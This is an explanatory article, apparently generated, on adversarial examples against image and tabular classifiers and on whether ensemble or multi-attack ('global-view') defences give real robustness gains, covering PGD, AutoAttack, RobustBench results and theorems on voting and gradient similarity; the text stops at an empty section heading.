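# Global-view defences against adversarial examples: pooling many attacks or classifiers, and whether the robustness gains hold

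## Adversarial examples, pooled defences and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, changing every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small to notice can make a classifier label it a truck. Most defences protect one classifier against one kind of attack. Pooled defences, also called global-view defences, combine several classifiers, prepare for several attacks, or do both. Researchers have reported large gains in robustness from pooling. In the wider field, though, many reported gains have shrunk or vanished once an attacker took the defence into account, so how far a gain can be trusted depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it.

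### Perturbation budgets and adversarial risk

A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is any valid input within distance ε of a correctly classified input x that receives a different class. The distance measure is chosen in advance, and ε is called the perturbation budget.

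The distance is nearly always a norm of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. The most common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. It is usually used for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

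Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered inputs a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still gets right under attack within the budget. For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Differences in accuracy are given in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is ten points, though a paper may also present it as a relative gain of 25%.

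Ordinary training minimises the expected loss of a model with parameters θ over examples x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

minimise over θ: E [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The quantity in the expectation is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, and its average over the data is the adversarial risk. If that worst loss is small enough at some input, no allowed perturbation can fool the model there. The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of δ, so an ordinary search is not guaranteed to find the maximum. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting how often it fails. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so the estimate can be too high but not too low.

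### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, its sign shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.
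3. Move every pixel value by a fixed small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget: wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, return it to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically for ten to a hundred rounds.

In symbols, x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ], where Π is the projection. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

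To test whether a better search could find much more damaging perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. This conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks they had in mind and badly for some others, as the cases of gradient masking below show.

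Adversarial training uses PGD as part of a defence. At each training step, PGD perturbs the batch, and the model learns from the perturbed examples with their correct labels. The attack approximates the inner maximum, and the parameter update works on the outer minimum. On CIFAR-10, this gave 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. Three years later, after many defences had been broken, Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

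Robust models are less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points below that of an ordinarily trained model with a matching architecture, and 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Across the whole study, about half of the matches use a closely related architecture because there was no published figure for the exact one. Much of the appeal of combining classifiers is the hope of recovering some of the lost accuracy.

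### Why adversarial examples transfer, and why that suggests pooling

An adversarial example computed on one network often fools another that the attacker has never seen. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data rely on similar features, so similar changes to an input raise their losses.

Suppose an attacker takes one sign step on network A, so that δ = ε · sign ∇L_A. To first order, the loss of network B then changes by δ · ∇L_B, which is ε times a sum over pixel values. Terms in this sum are positive where the two gradients agree in sign and negative where they disagree. If the gradients largely agree, the example transfers. If they are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel and network B's loss barely changes.

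The main argument for pooling classifiers is that if several networks could be made vulnerable to different perturbations, an example that fooled one would not fool the others, and they could outvote it. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, survey methods that try to achieve this. Some reward members for spreading their wrong guesses differently from one another. Another, transferability reduced smooth training, directly penalises similarity between members' loss gradients.

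The argument has a gap because it considers only an attacker who targets one member and hopes the same perturbation fools the rest. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble can run PGD on its combined output to look for a global adversarial example, a single perturbation that defeats enough members at once. Low transfer between members makes such a perturbation harder to find by accident, but does not establish whether such perturbations are rare.

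Some defences pool attacks because robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over poorly to another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested two ResNet-18 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network with ℓ∞ adversarial training kept 57.6% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, but only 5.3% under ℓ1 attack with a budget of 12. The network with ℓ2 adversarial training scored 44.1% and 43.1% respectively under the same two attacks. A defender who cannot predict the attacker's norm will care about union accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any one of those attacks, so it is at most 5.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

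Training a network on several kinds of attack together does not necessarily make it more robust than training it on one. An earlier network in the same test, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at once, scored 41.3%, 58.9% and 35.5% under the three norms, all lower than the network trained on ℓ2 attacks alone (43.1%, 77.1% and 44.1%). Different teams trained the two networks by different recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling, but it suggests that the rest of the recipe can matter more.

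### How an ensemble merges its answers

Each classifier in an ensemble is a member, and the rule that merges the members' answers is the combiner. The average combiner takes the mean of the members' class probabilities. For each class, the maximum combiner takes the highest probability that any member gives it. Voting gives each member one vote, whatever its confidence. Deng and Mu also describe synergy of experts, which assigns each input to the most confident member. A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each query.

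These rules fail on different inputs, so an attacker who knows which one is in use can target its weakness. Suppose three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, with a single wrong class taking the remainder. The average (0.57) and the maximum (0.9 against 0.6) both pick the correct class, but the vote goes against it by two to one. Now suppose an attacker drives the first member's probability for the correct class down to 0.01, while the other two stay at 0.7. The vote is right, but the average is wrong because it falls to 0.47, and the maximum is wrong because the first member now gives the wrong class 0.99.

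### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the defended model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, while a transfer attack reuses examples built on another model. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate under white-box attack and 64% accurate under black-box and transfer attack. Papers that report only transfer results are therefore using the easier test.

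Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack runs the same way against every model, while an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Standard PGD is white-box and static. It uses the model's gradients but includes no check for whether they are useless.

The most common reason for inflated results is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to an attack. Croce and Hein give an unusually clear example. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches one. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a large constant pushes the probabilities to that extreme without changing the model's answers. One published CIFAR-10 defence had scores so large that, in ordinary computer arithmetic, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. PGD therefore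 had no usable gradient to follow, and the model looked robust. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradients, and the measured robustness dropped.

Transfer attacks can also reveal gradient masking. One entry on RobustBench adds a neural differential-equation block to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy is 71.28% under the leaderboard's standard white-box test, but falls to 64.20% when adversarial examples computed on the original network are added. Some of these examples succeeded where attacks on the modified network had failed, which should not happen if the modified network's gradients are informative.

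### AutoAttack

By 2020, poorly chosen attack settings had made many published results unreliable. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines could get their evaluation wrong. In response, they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so an AutoAttack score is a union accuracy.

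Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step, 2ε, and checks its progress at set points. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. The first version maximises cross-entropy. The second uses the difference of logits ratio, a loss devised by Croce and Hein. In its basic form, this is the gap between the correct class's raw score and the best rival's, divided by the gap between the first and third highest scores. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ratio, so the masking trick above has no effect on it. AutoAttack uses the targeted form of this loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 per image.

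The choice of loss mattered more than the search method. Across the study's deterministic ℓ∞ models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy and 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss. Switching Auto-PGD to the new ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%. Croce and Hein then ran the full set of attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

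Running four different attacks is a precaution whose benefit depends on the model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a large difference on a face-recognition network with a defence originally meant to protect training data. Square Attack alone left 88.8% accuracy, FAB left 16.9%, each version of Auto-PGD left 0.9%, and all four together left 0%. For conventional adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack are close to redundant. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a November paper on fast adversarial training, reports that these two attacks succeeded on no inputs where Auto-PGD had failed.

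### The RobustBench standings

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models and ranks them. Its maintainers regard adaptive attacks as complementary, since nobody can standardise an attack that has to be designed afresh for each defence. They accept such evaluations from outside and list the lowest figure that anyone has obtained as the best known robust accuracy. The ranking follows that figure. These were the first eight CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 in April 2026:

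| Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same, with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS (two networks) | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
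| 7 | RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing (two networks and a mixing network) | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |

The top five models are all single networks. The first owes its place to its size and training data, which includes 300 million synthetic images. Ensembles rank sixth and eighth, and both pair a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a ResNet-152, which recovers clean accuracy. MixedNUTS has 1.94 points more clean accuracy and 0.98 points less robust accuracy than the single network in fifth place, which has the same architecture as MixedNUTS's robust member and also used 50 million synthetic images. Bunzel found that a mixture of this kind had the smallest clean-accuracy gap of all 98 models, 4.27 points behind the best ordinary classifier. In these top-ranked results, pooling classifiers gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy,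 but not the highest robustness.

MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, illustrates the purpose of the last column. It would rank first by AutoAttack alone, and Bunzel, who ranks by the raw score, names it the most robust model. But an attack that replaces the suppression step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers its score by 2.18 points in one case and 3.14 in the other.

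The rankings have barely changed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same WideResNet-94-16 first, and Bunzel's July snapshot contains no CIFAR-10 model published after 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a randomised model that had no adversarial training. That result comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with each gradient averaged over 20 random draws, so it is not directly comparable with those in the table above. The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model and data size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people as well.

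### How much AutoAttack misses

A leaderboard's robustness scores would mean little if stronger attacks lowered them all by ten points. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested how well the scores of ten top-ranked CIFAR-10 models held up. They started with their new attack, which maximises the gap between the probability of the most likely wrong class and that of the correct class, then added 16 other attacks one after another. They counted an image as robust only if the model still classified it correctly under all 17 attacks.

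For nine of the ten models, accuracy under the full set was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. These small differences suggest that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what current gradient attacks can find against single adversarially trained networks. The tenth model, the adaptive-smoothing mixture, was the only one that combines networks, and its accuracy fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%.

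A difference of one point is still small, but the mixture also stands out in the other measurements. Plain PGD with cross-entropy overstated the mixture's robustness by 6.9 points relative to AutoAttack, compared with 2.9 for the top single network in the study. On ImageNet, the gaps were 9.2 points for a mixture and 2.2 for a large single network. Two mixtures are little evidence, but the results are consistent with the claim that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of ensembles. Adaptive attacks on ensembles test that claim more rigorously.

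Changing the images had a far larger effect than adding attacks. Xie and colleagues attacked five leading ImageNet models on a million captioned web pictures and counted how often each model's answer stayed the same. That share fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19% on the web pictures. A leaderboard score measures robustness on the benchmark's images, and apparently not much beyond them.

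*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced the manual choice of four attacks with an automatic one, still at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues also drop the single budget. Their ensembles consist of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, rather than for any such perturbation within ε. Robust accuracy at a given ε is then the share of images for which the smallest perturbation found by any attack is larger than ε, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

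A greedy procedure chooses the attacks, starting with none and repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack most improves the estimate per unit of computation. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, their ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models and gave scores 1.5 points lower on average; one ImageNet model's score dropped from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ1, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. Under ℓ∞, the norm of the main leaderboards, it did so on only 5, and AutoAttack's scores were 0.2 points lower on average. As in the 17-attack study, attacks have little room to improve at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and more room under norms that fewer people have worked on.

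The curves also show that the ranking of defences depends on the perturbation budget. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places as the budget varied, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. A defence that beats another by a point or two at 8/255 may lose to it at another budget.

The method's designers acknowledge a limitation that matters for pooled defences. All the attacks in their pool are white-box and gradient-based, so a defence that masks its gradients, or contains a step with no usable gradient, could still appear more robust than it is. The 30 models also do not include the adaptive-smoothing mixture, whose measured robustness changed most when Xie and colleagues added attacks.

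## What theorems say about many attackers and many classifiers

A theorem can prove that a defence is robust, which a failed attack cannot, but only for classifiers and attackers that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Several theorems support the idea that pooling improves robustness, and they differ in how much freedom they leave the attacker. The most encouraging ones assume that the members of an ensemble fail on different inputs, but an attacker with access to all the members will try to make them fail on the same input.

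### A family of attackers against a family of classifiers

Le, Bui and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "global view" in *On Global-view Based Defense via Adversarial Attack and Defense Risk Guaranteed Bounds*. They model a family of attackers facing a family of classifiers, and their main mathematical tool is a new class of f-divergences.

An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If outcome x has probability p(x) under P and q(x) under Q, the divergence is

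D(P, Q) = Σ q(x) · f( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. When the distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. *On the mixed f-divergence for multiple pairs of measures* (2013) presents the definition as a generalisation of the variational distance, for which f(t) = |t − 1|. Other choices of f give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory, and many others.

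Divergence limits how accurate a classifier can be. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs, which are equally common, by a single feature: 80% of the cats and 50% of the dogs have pointed ears. The variational distance between the two distributions is 0.6. The best possible rule calls animals with pointed ears cats and the rest dogs, and it is wrong 35% of the time. If an attacker alters some of the pictures so that 70% of the cats and 60% of the dogs have pointed ears, the distance falls to 0.2 and the lowest possible error rises to 45%. An ensemble of any size whose members all see the same altered pictures cannot get below that error.

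A benchmark with ten classes needs a measure that compares ten distributions at once. Mathematicians had already extended f-divergences from two distributions to several, and Le and colleagues developed their own family of such divergences to study attackers and defenders. They treat attack and defence as a game, define one joint risk for both sides, and prove upper and lower bounds on it. For a related game, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that an equilibrium exists when the attacker and the classifier can both randomise.

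Risk is an average over many inputs, so bounds on it do not certify the answer for any particular image. Le and colleagues also based a practical defence on the theory. They report that a global view can improve robustness on benchmark datasets "if exploited appropriately".

### Majority votes and independent failures

A simpler argument for pooling concerns votes. Suppose an attack fools each of five members on 30% of inputs, and the ensemble follows the majority. If the members fail independently of one another, the vote is wrong whenever three, four or five of them fail at once:

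10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 ≈ 0.163

If five classifiers are each wrong on 30% of inputs and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 16.3% of inputs, a little over half the rate of a single classifier. If the same inputs fool all five, the vote is wrong on 30% of inputs, which is no better than a single classifier.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, formalised this argument as two theorems. A Rashomon set consists of all the models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. These models can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so they are natural candidates for an ensemble.

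One theorem covers an odd number k of members with independent failures. If an attack fools each member with a probability of at most p, and p is below one half, the probability of a wrong majority is at most

exp( −k · D(½, p) ) = ( 2√(p(1 − p)) )^k

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a fair coin and a coin that comes up heads with probability p. For p = 0.3, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.917, so each extra member lowers the bound by about 8%. With five members the bound is 65%, far above the exact figure of 16.3%. With 25 members it is 11%, against an exact figure of 1.7%, and with 101 members it is below 0.02%.

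When members fail independently, voting helps only if p is below one half. If an attack fools each member on 60% of inputs, the majority is wrong on 68% of inputs with five members and on 85% with 25. White-box attacks fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on 54% of inputs, so it would not meet this condition, though the best networks on RobustBench, at about 26%, would.

The other theorem replaces independence with a limit ρ on the correlation between any two members' failures. Writing v for p(1 − p), the probability of a wrong majority is then at most

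v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / [ v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) + k(½ − p)² ]

For p = 0.3, this formula gives the following upper limits on the rate of wrong majorities:

| Correlation limit ρ | 5 members | 25 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 32% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 42% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 55% | 51% |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of diverse, decorrelated models is robust, but the formula's guarantee requires very little correlation. A single member is wrong on 30% of inputs, and the formula guarantees a lower error rate for an ensemble, even one of unlimited size, only if the correlation ρ is below about 0.08.

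These are worst-case limits, and a real ensemble may do much better, but an attack can in principle reach them. Suppose an attack fools exactly three of the five members on half of the inputs and none on the rest, with each member fooled equally often. Each member is then wrong on 30% of inputs, as before, but the vote is wrong on 50%, which is worse than if all the failures had coincided. The correlation between members is only 0.29. In a very large ensemble with the same error rate per member, an attack that fools either a bare majority or no members makes the vote wrong on 60% of inputs, exactly the theorem's limit for that correlation. Low correlation therefore doesn't guarantee a robust vote, because an attacker has no reason to fool more members than the vote requires.

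*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) bounds two slightly relaxed forms of adversarial risk for a weighted vote of classifiers, without assuming that the classifiers fail independently. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the vote's error on new data using its error on the training data and the divergence between the final weights and weights chosen in advance. In the paper's experiments, the error under attack also stayed below the bounds, which were low enough to be informative. The attacks were PGD and an iterated fast gradient sign method, so these results do not cover a stronger attack designed for the vote.

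### Attacks on every member at once

Both Rashomon-set theorems allow any rule for perturbing inputs, including one that takes every member of the set into account, but their assumptions may not hold under such a rule. Failure rates and correlations depend on the attack as well as the models, so members that fail independently under one attack may fail together under another.

For example, suppose an attacker has ten candidate perturbations for each input, and each candidate fools each of the five members independently with probability 0.3. If the attacker picks a candidate at random, the vote is wrong on 16.3% of inputs. If the attacker tries all ten against the ensemble, at least one defeats the vote on 83% of inputs. The same search defeats a single member on 97% of inputs, so the ensemble still helps, but proportionally much less. If the attacker always keeps the candidate that fools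 the most members, each member's failure rate rises from 30% to 62%, above the limit of one half in both theorems. Gradient-based attacks search far more efficiently than this.

Linear classifiers show what the attacker is doing geometrically. Such a classifier has a weight vector w and answers according to the sign of w · x. Its margin, y(w · x) for a label y of 1 or −1, is positive when the answer is right. Hsu and colleagues prove that an attack on a model with weights u, using an ℓ2 budget of ε, lowers the margin of another model w by

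ε · ‖w‖ · cos(w, u)

where cos(w, u) is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If they are at right angles, the attack has no effect on the second model. A defender who notices an attack on one model can then switch to the other, a strategy that Hsu and colleagues call reactive robustness.

An attacker who knows both models can choose a direction halfway between the best directions for attacking each one. If the models' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, this lowers both margins by ε/√2, or 0.71ε. To defeat a vote of five such models, the attacker needs to fool only three, and can lower each of their margins by ε/√3, or 0.58ε. Diversity weakens the joint attack but does not prevent it, because an attacker with 1.73 times the budget can lower all three margins by ε, as much as the original budget could lower one.

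Even this advantage can disappear under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice on benchmarks. Suppose three linear members each use a different third of the pixels. Their weight vectors are at right angles, and an attack on one has no effect on the others. But an ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can alter all three thirds at once and harm each member as much as if it were the only target.

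In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer. On six tabular datasets, including records of credit risk and criminal reoffending, they computed between about 100,000 and 1.5 million near-optimal decision trees, attacked the best one, and tested the rest on the same perturbed inputs. Trees whose predictions on unaltered data differed more from the attacked tree's tended to be more accurate on the perturbed inputs. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

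Part of the trend follows from the fact that two models' error rates on a set of attacked inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If an attack raises its target's error to 90%, a model that disagrees with the target on 10% of the attacked inputs must have an error of at least 80%. Disagreement is therefore necessary for a second model to do better, but it is not sufficient when there are more than two classes, because the models can disagree and both be wrong.

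Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target several models at once, but argue that this is difficult because it takes a lot of computation and because a perturbation that works against several diverse models may not exist. They also report that switching trees remained useful under such attacks. The computational argument is weaker for neural networks, where an attacker can obtain the gradient of the combined output with one backward pass per member. Whether a joint perturbation exists depends on the models and the perturbation budget. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that any single measure of diversity guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks.

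### Gradient similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (2021), which introduced transferability reduced smooth training, gives lower and upper bounds on transfer between two differentiable models F and G, such as neural networks. The bounds depend on two properties of the pair.

The theorems use two quantities. The first is the cosine similarity between two models' loss gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The second is the smoothness of each model. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance the input moves, so a small β means the gradient at one point is a good guide to the loss nearby. The theorems cover targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, and limit the change to the input to an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. An attack transfers if both models classify the original input correctly and both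 assign the altered input to the attacker's class.

The argument for the upper bound runs as follows.

1. On a clean input, the loss for the correct class is usually small, while the loss for the attacker's class is at least some value ℓ_min. To change a model's answer, the perturbation has to close this gap.
2. If no gradient is longer than B, the perturbation can lower the loss for the attacker's class by about εB at most. It can raise the loss for the correct class by about εB times the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and that loss's gradient. Curvature adds at most βε² in total.
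3. No direction lines up with the gradients of both models unless those gradients agree. If their cosine similarity is at most S, the best compromise lies halfway between them, and for at least one model the cosine in step 2 is at most √((1 + S)/2).
4. The attack can therefore succeed on both models only where one of them already had a high loss on the clean input. If the average clean losses, ξ_F and ξ_G, are low, there cannot be many such inputs.

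Putting the steps together gives

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ]

provided that the denominator is positive. Nothing in the argument depends on which model the attacker had in mind, so the bound also covers a perturbation optimised against both. In this respect it is stronger than a theorem that assumes independent failures.

The bound's weakness is that gradient similarity has only a small effect on it. The factor 1 + √((1 + S)/2) is 2 for identical gradients and 1.71 for orthogonal ones, where the square root is the same 0.71 as in the linear example. Making the gradients orthogonal extends the range of budgets to which the bound applies by at most 17%. At smaller budgets, the same steps applied to one model already limit how often an attack can fool it, and the second model adds little. Opposite gradients would lower the factor to 1, but models with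 opposite gradients contradict each other, so the training method pushes the gradients towards right angles instead.

Smoothness can matter more than the angle between the gradients. Suppose ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and the two clean losses add up to 0.4. If βε² is 0.2, the bound is 22% for identical gradients and 19% for orthogonal ones. If βε² rises to 1.5, the bound for orthogonal gradients becomes 50%. Smoothness matters because a gradient describes the loss only close to one point. If the loss surface is rough, the gradient can change direction within the perturbation budget, so two models whose gradients are orthogonal at the original image may share a weakness a short distance away. *TRS* points out that two decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together even when the gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere.

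The lower bound has the form C − K√(1 − S′), where S′ is the smallest gradient similarity at any input and C and K depend on the models' accuracy and smoothness. The guaranteed rate of transfer rises as the gradients become more alike. Greater smoothness also raises the bound, so smoothing the models helps only if their gradients also differ.

The upper bound is hard to apply to a real ensemble for several reasons. S is the largest similarity at any input and for any label, so a single input with aligned gradients sets it to 1. Training can reduce the similarity at the training images, but the maximum over all inputs remains unknown. ℓ_min is also taken over every input, including some that really belong to the attacker's class and have a loss close to zero. These inputs make the bound uninformative unless the minimum is restricted to images of other classes. Finally, the bound is for an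 ℓ2 budget, and orthogonal gradients offer less protection under ℓ∞, as the three members that look at different pixels show.

### Two networks on ambiguous pairs

Deng and Mu compare an ensemble of two networks directly with a single network, on inputs that a robust network finds hard to separate. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each training image, so the network's output changes slowly as the image changes. This becomes a handicap when two images of different classes lie close together. Deng and Mu call two such images an ambiguous pair if the ℓ2 distance between them is at most

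1 / ( J · B · √(C(λ² − ξ)) )

In this formula, C is the number of classes, λ limits the curvature of the loss, B limits a quantity computed from the network's weights and activations, and ξ is a constant no greater than λ². J is an adjustable number above 2, and a larger J requires the images to be closer together.

They prove in Theorem 4.1 that an ensemble of two networks has a lower expected error than one network, on average over ambiguous pairs. The result holds for both the average and the maximum combiner.

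For example, take a picture of a cat and a very similar picture of a dog. Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for the cat picture and 0.6 for the dog picture, so it gets the dog wrong. Network B gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for the dog picture and 0.6 for the cat picture, so it gets the cat wrong. On both pictures, the correct class has an average probability of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.8, while the wrong class has an average of 0.4 and a maximum of 0.6. The ensemble therefore gets both pictures right, whether it uses the average or the maximum. If the two networks had erred towards the same class, the ensemble would have got one picture wrong, the same as either network. Averaged over both cases, the ensemble makes fewer errors than either network.

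The example works because each network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Deng and Mu make this a condition of the theorem and call it acceptability. For either image of a pair, with a probability of at least 42.5%, the network must classify that image correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J and assign the other image to the same class with a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J. The condition also requires low scores for all the remaining classes.

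Deng and Mu describe this condition as excluding classifiers that perform too badly, but it also excludes very good ones. Being right about only the cat and being right about only the dog are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities, each at least 42.5%, add up to at least 85%. The network must therefore get exactly one image of the pair right at least 85% of the time, which puts its accuracy on ambiguous pairs between 42.5% and 57.5%. The theorem doesn't cover a network that has learned to separate most of these pairs.

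The theorem also covers only ensembles of exactly two multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Deng and Mu tested iGAT, their training method based on the theorem, on ensembles of eight convolutional networks, which the theorem does not cover. It proves that the error falls but gives no minimum reduction, and it does not cover accuracy on inputs outside an ambiguous pair. It also compares two networks with only one of the same type, so one larger network might do just as well.

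Most importantly for robustness, the theorem does not include an attacker. The ambiguous pairs come from a fixed dataset, chosen to resemble the hard cases that adversarial training creates. An attacker who knew the combiner would search for an input near the cat picture that the average of the two networks misclassifies, and the theorem does not limit how often that search succeeds.

### Attackers who pool models

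Attackers can pool models too. Adversarial examples built on several substitute models, called surrogates, are more likely to transfer than those built on one. Hsu and colleagues note that *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that diversity among the surrogates strengthens the attack, and describe their own work as the defender's side of the same phenomenon.

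A first-order calculation shows why diversity helps here. Suppose that all loss gradients have length 1, that each surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of t with the target's, and that any two surrogates have a similarity of s. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget who moves along the average of m surrogate gradients then has a similarity with the target of

t · √( m / (1 + (m − 1)s) )

To first order, the rise in the target's loss is proportional to this number. If t is 0.25, an attack using one surrogate raises the loss a quarter as much as a white-box step. With four surrogates, it achieves 29% of the white-box rise if they resemble one another closely (s = 0.64), 38% if they are as different from each other as from the target (s = 0.25), and 50% if they are orthogonal (s = 0). Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that are peculiar to one surrogate and keep the parts that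 all the models share. The less the surrogates have in common, the more the average is dominated by features that other models, including the target, are likely to use.

Diversity therefore helps the defender and the attacker in different ways. A defender benefits only if the defended members differ from the attacker's surrogates, which lowers t. Making the members differ from one another does not by itself lower t, and neither does adding more members. If every member is equally similar to the surrogates, the average rise in the members' losses is the same for two members as for twenty. An attacker benefits from surrogates that differ from one another, and can collect them from any public source.

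A defender who publishes members of the ensemble gives attackers some of the best surrogates available. Hsu and colleagues advise organisations to keep a diverse set of models internally and limit what they release, to protect privacy. In their experiments, outsiders could reconstruct the training data more accurately from a varied collection of released trees than from a similar number of near-identical ones. The same advice applies to robustness, because an attacker who has the members themselves no longer needs attacks to transfer from other models.

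## Benchmark tests of ensembles trained to fail on different inputs

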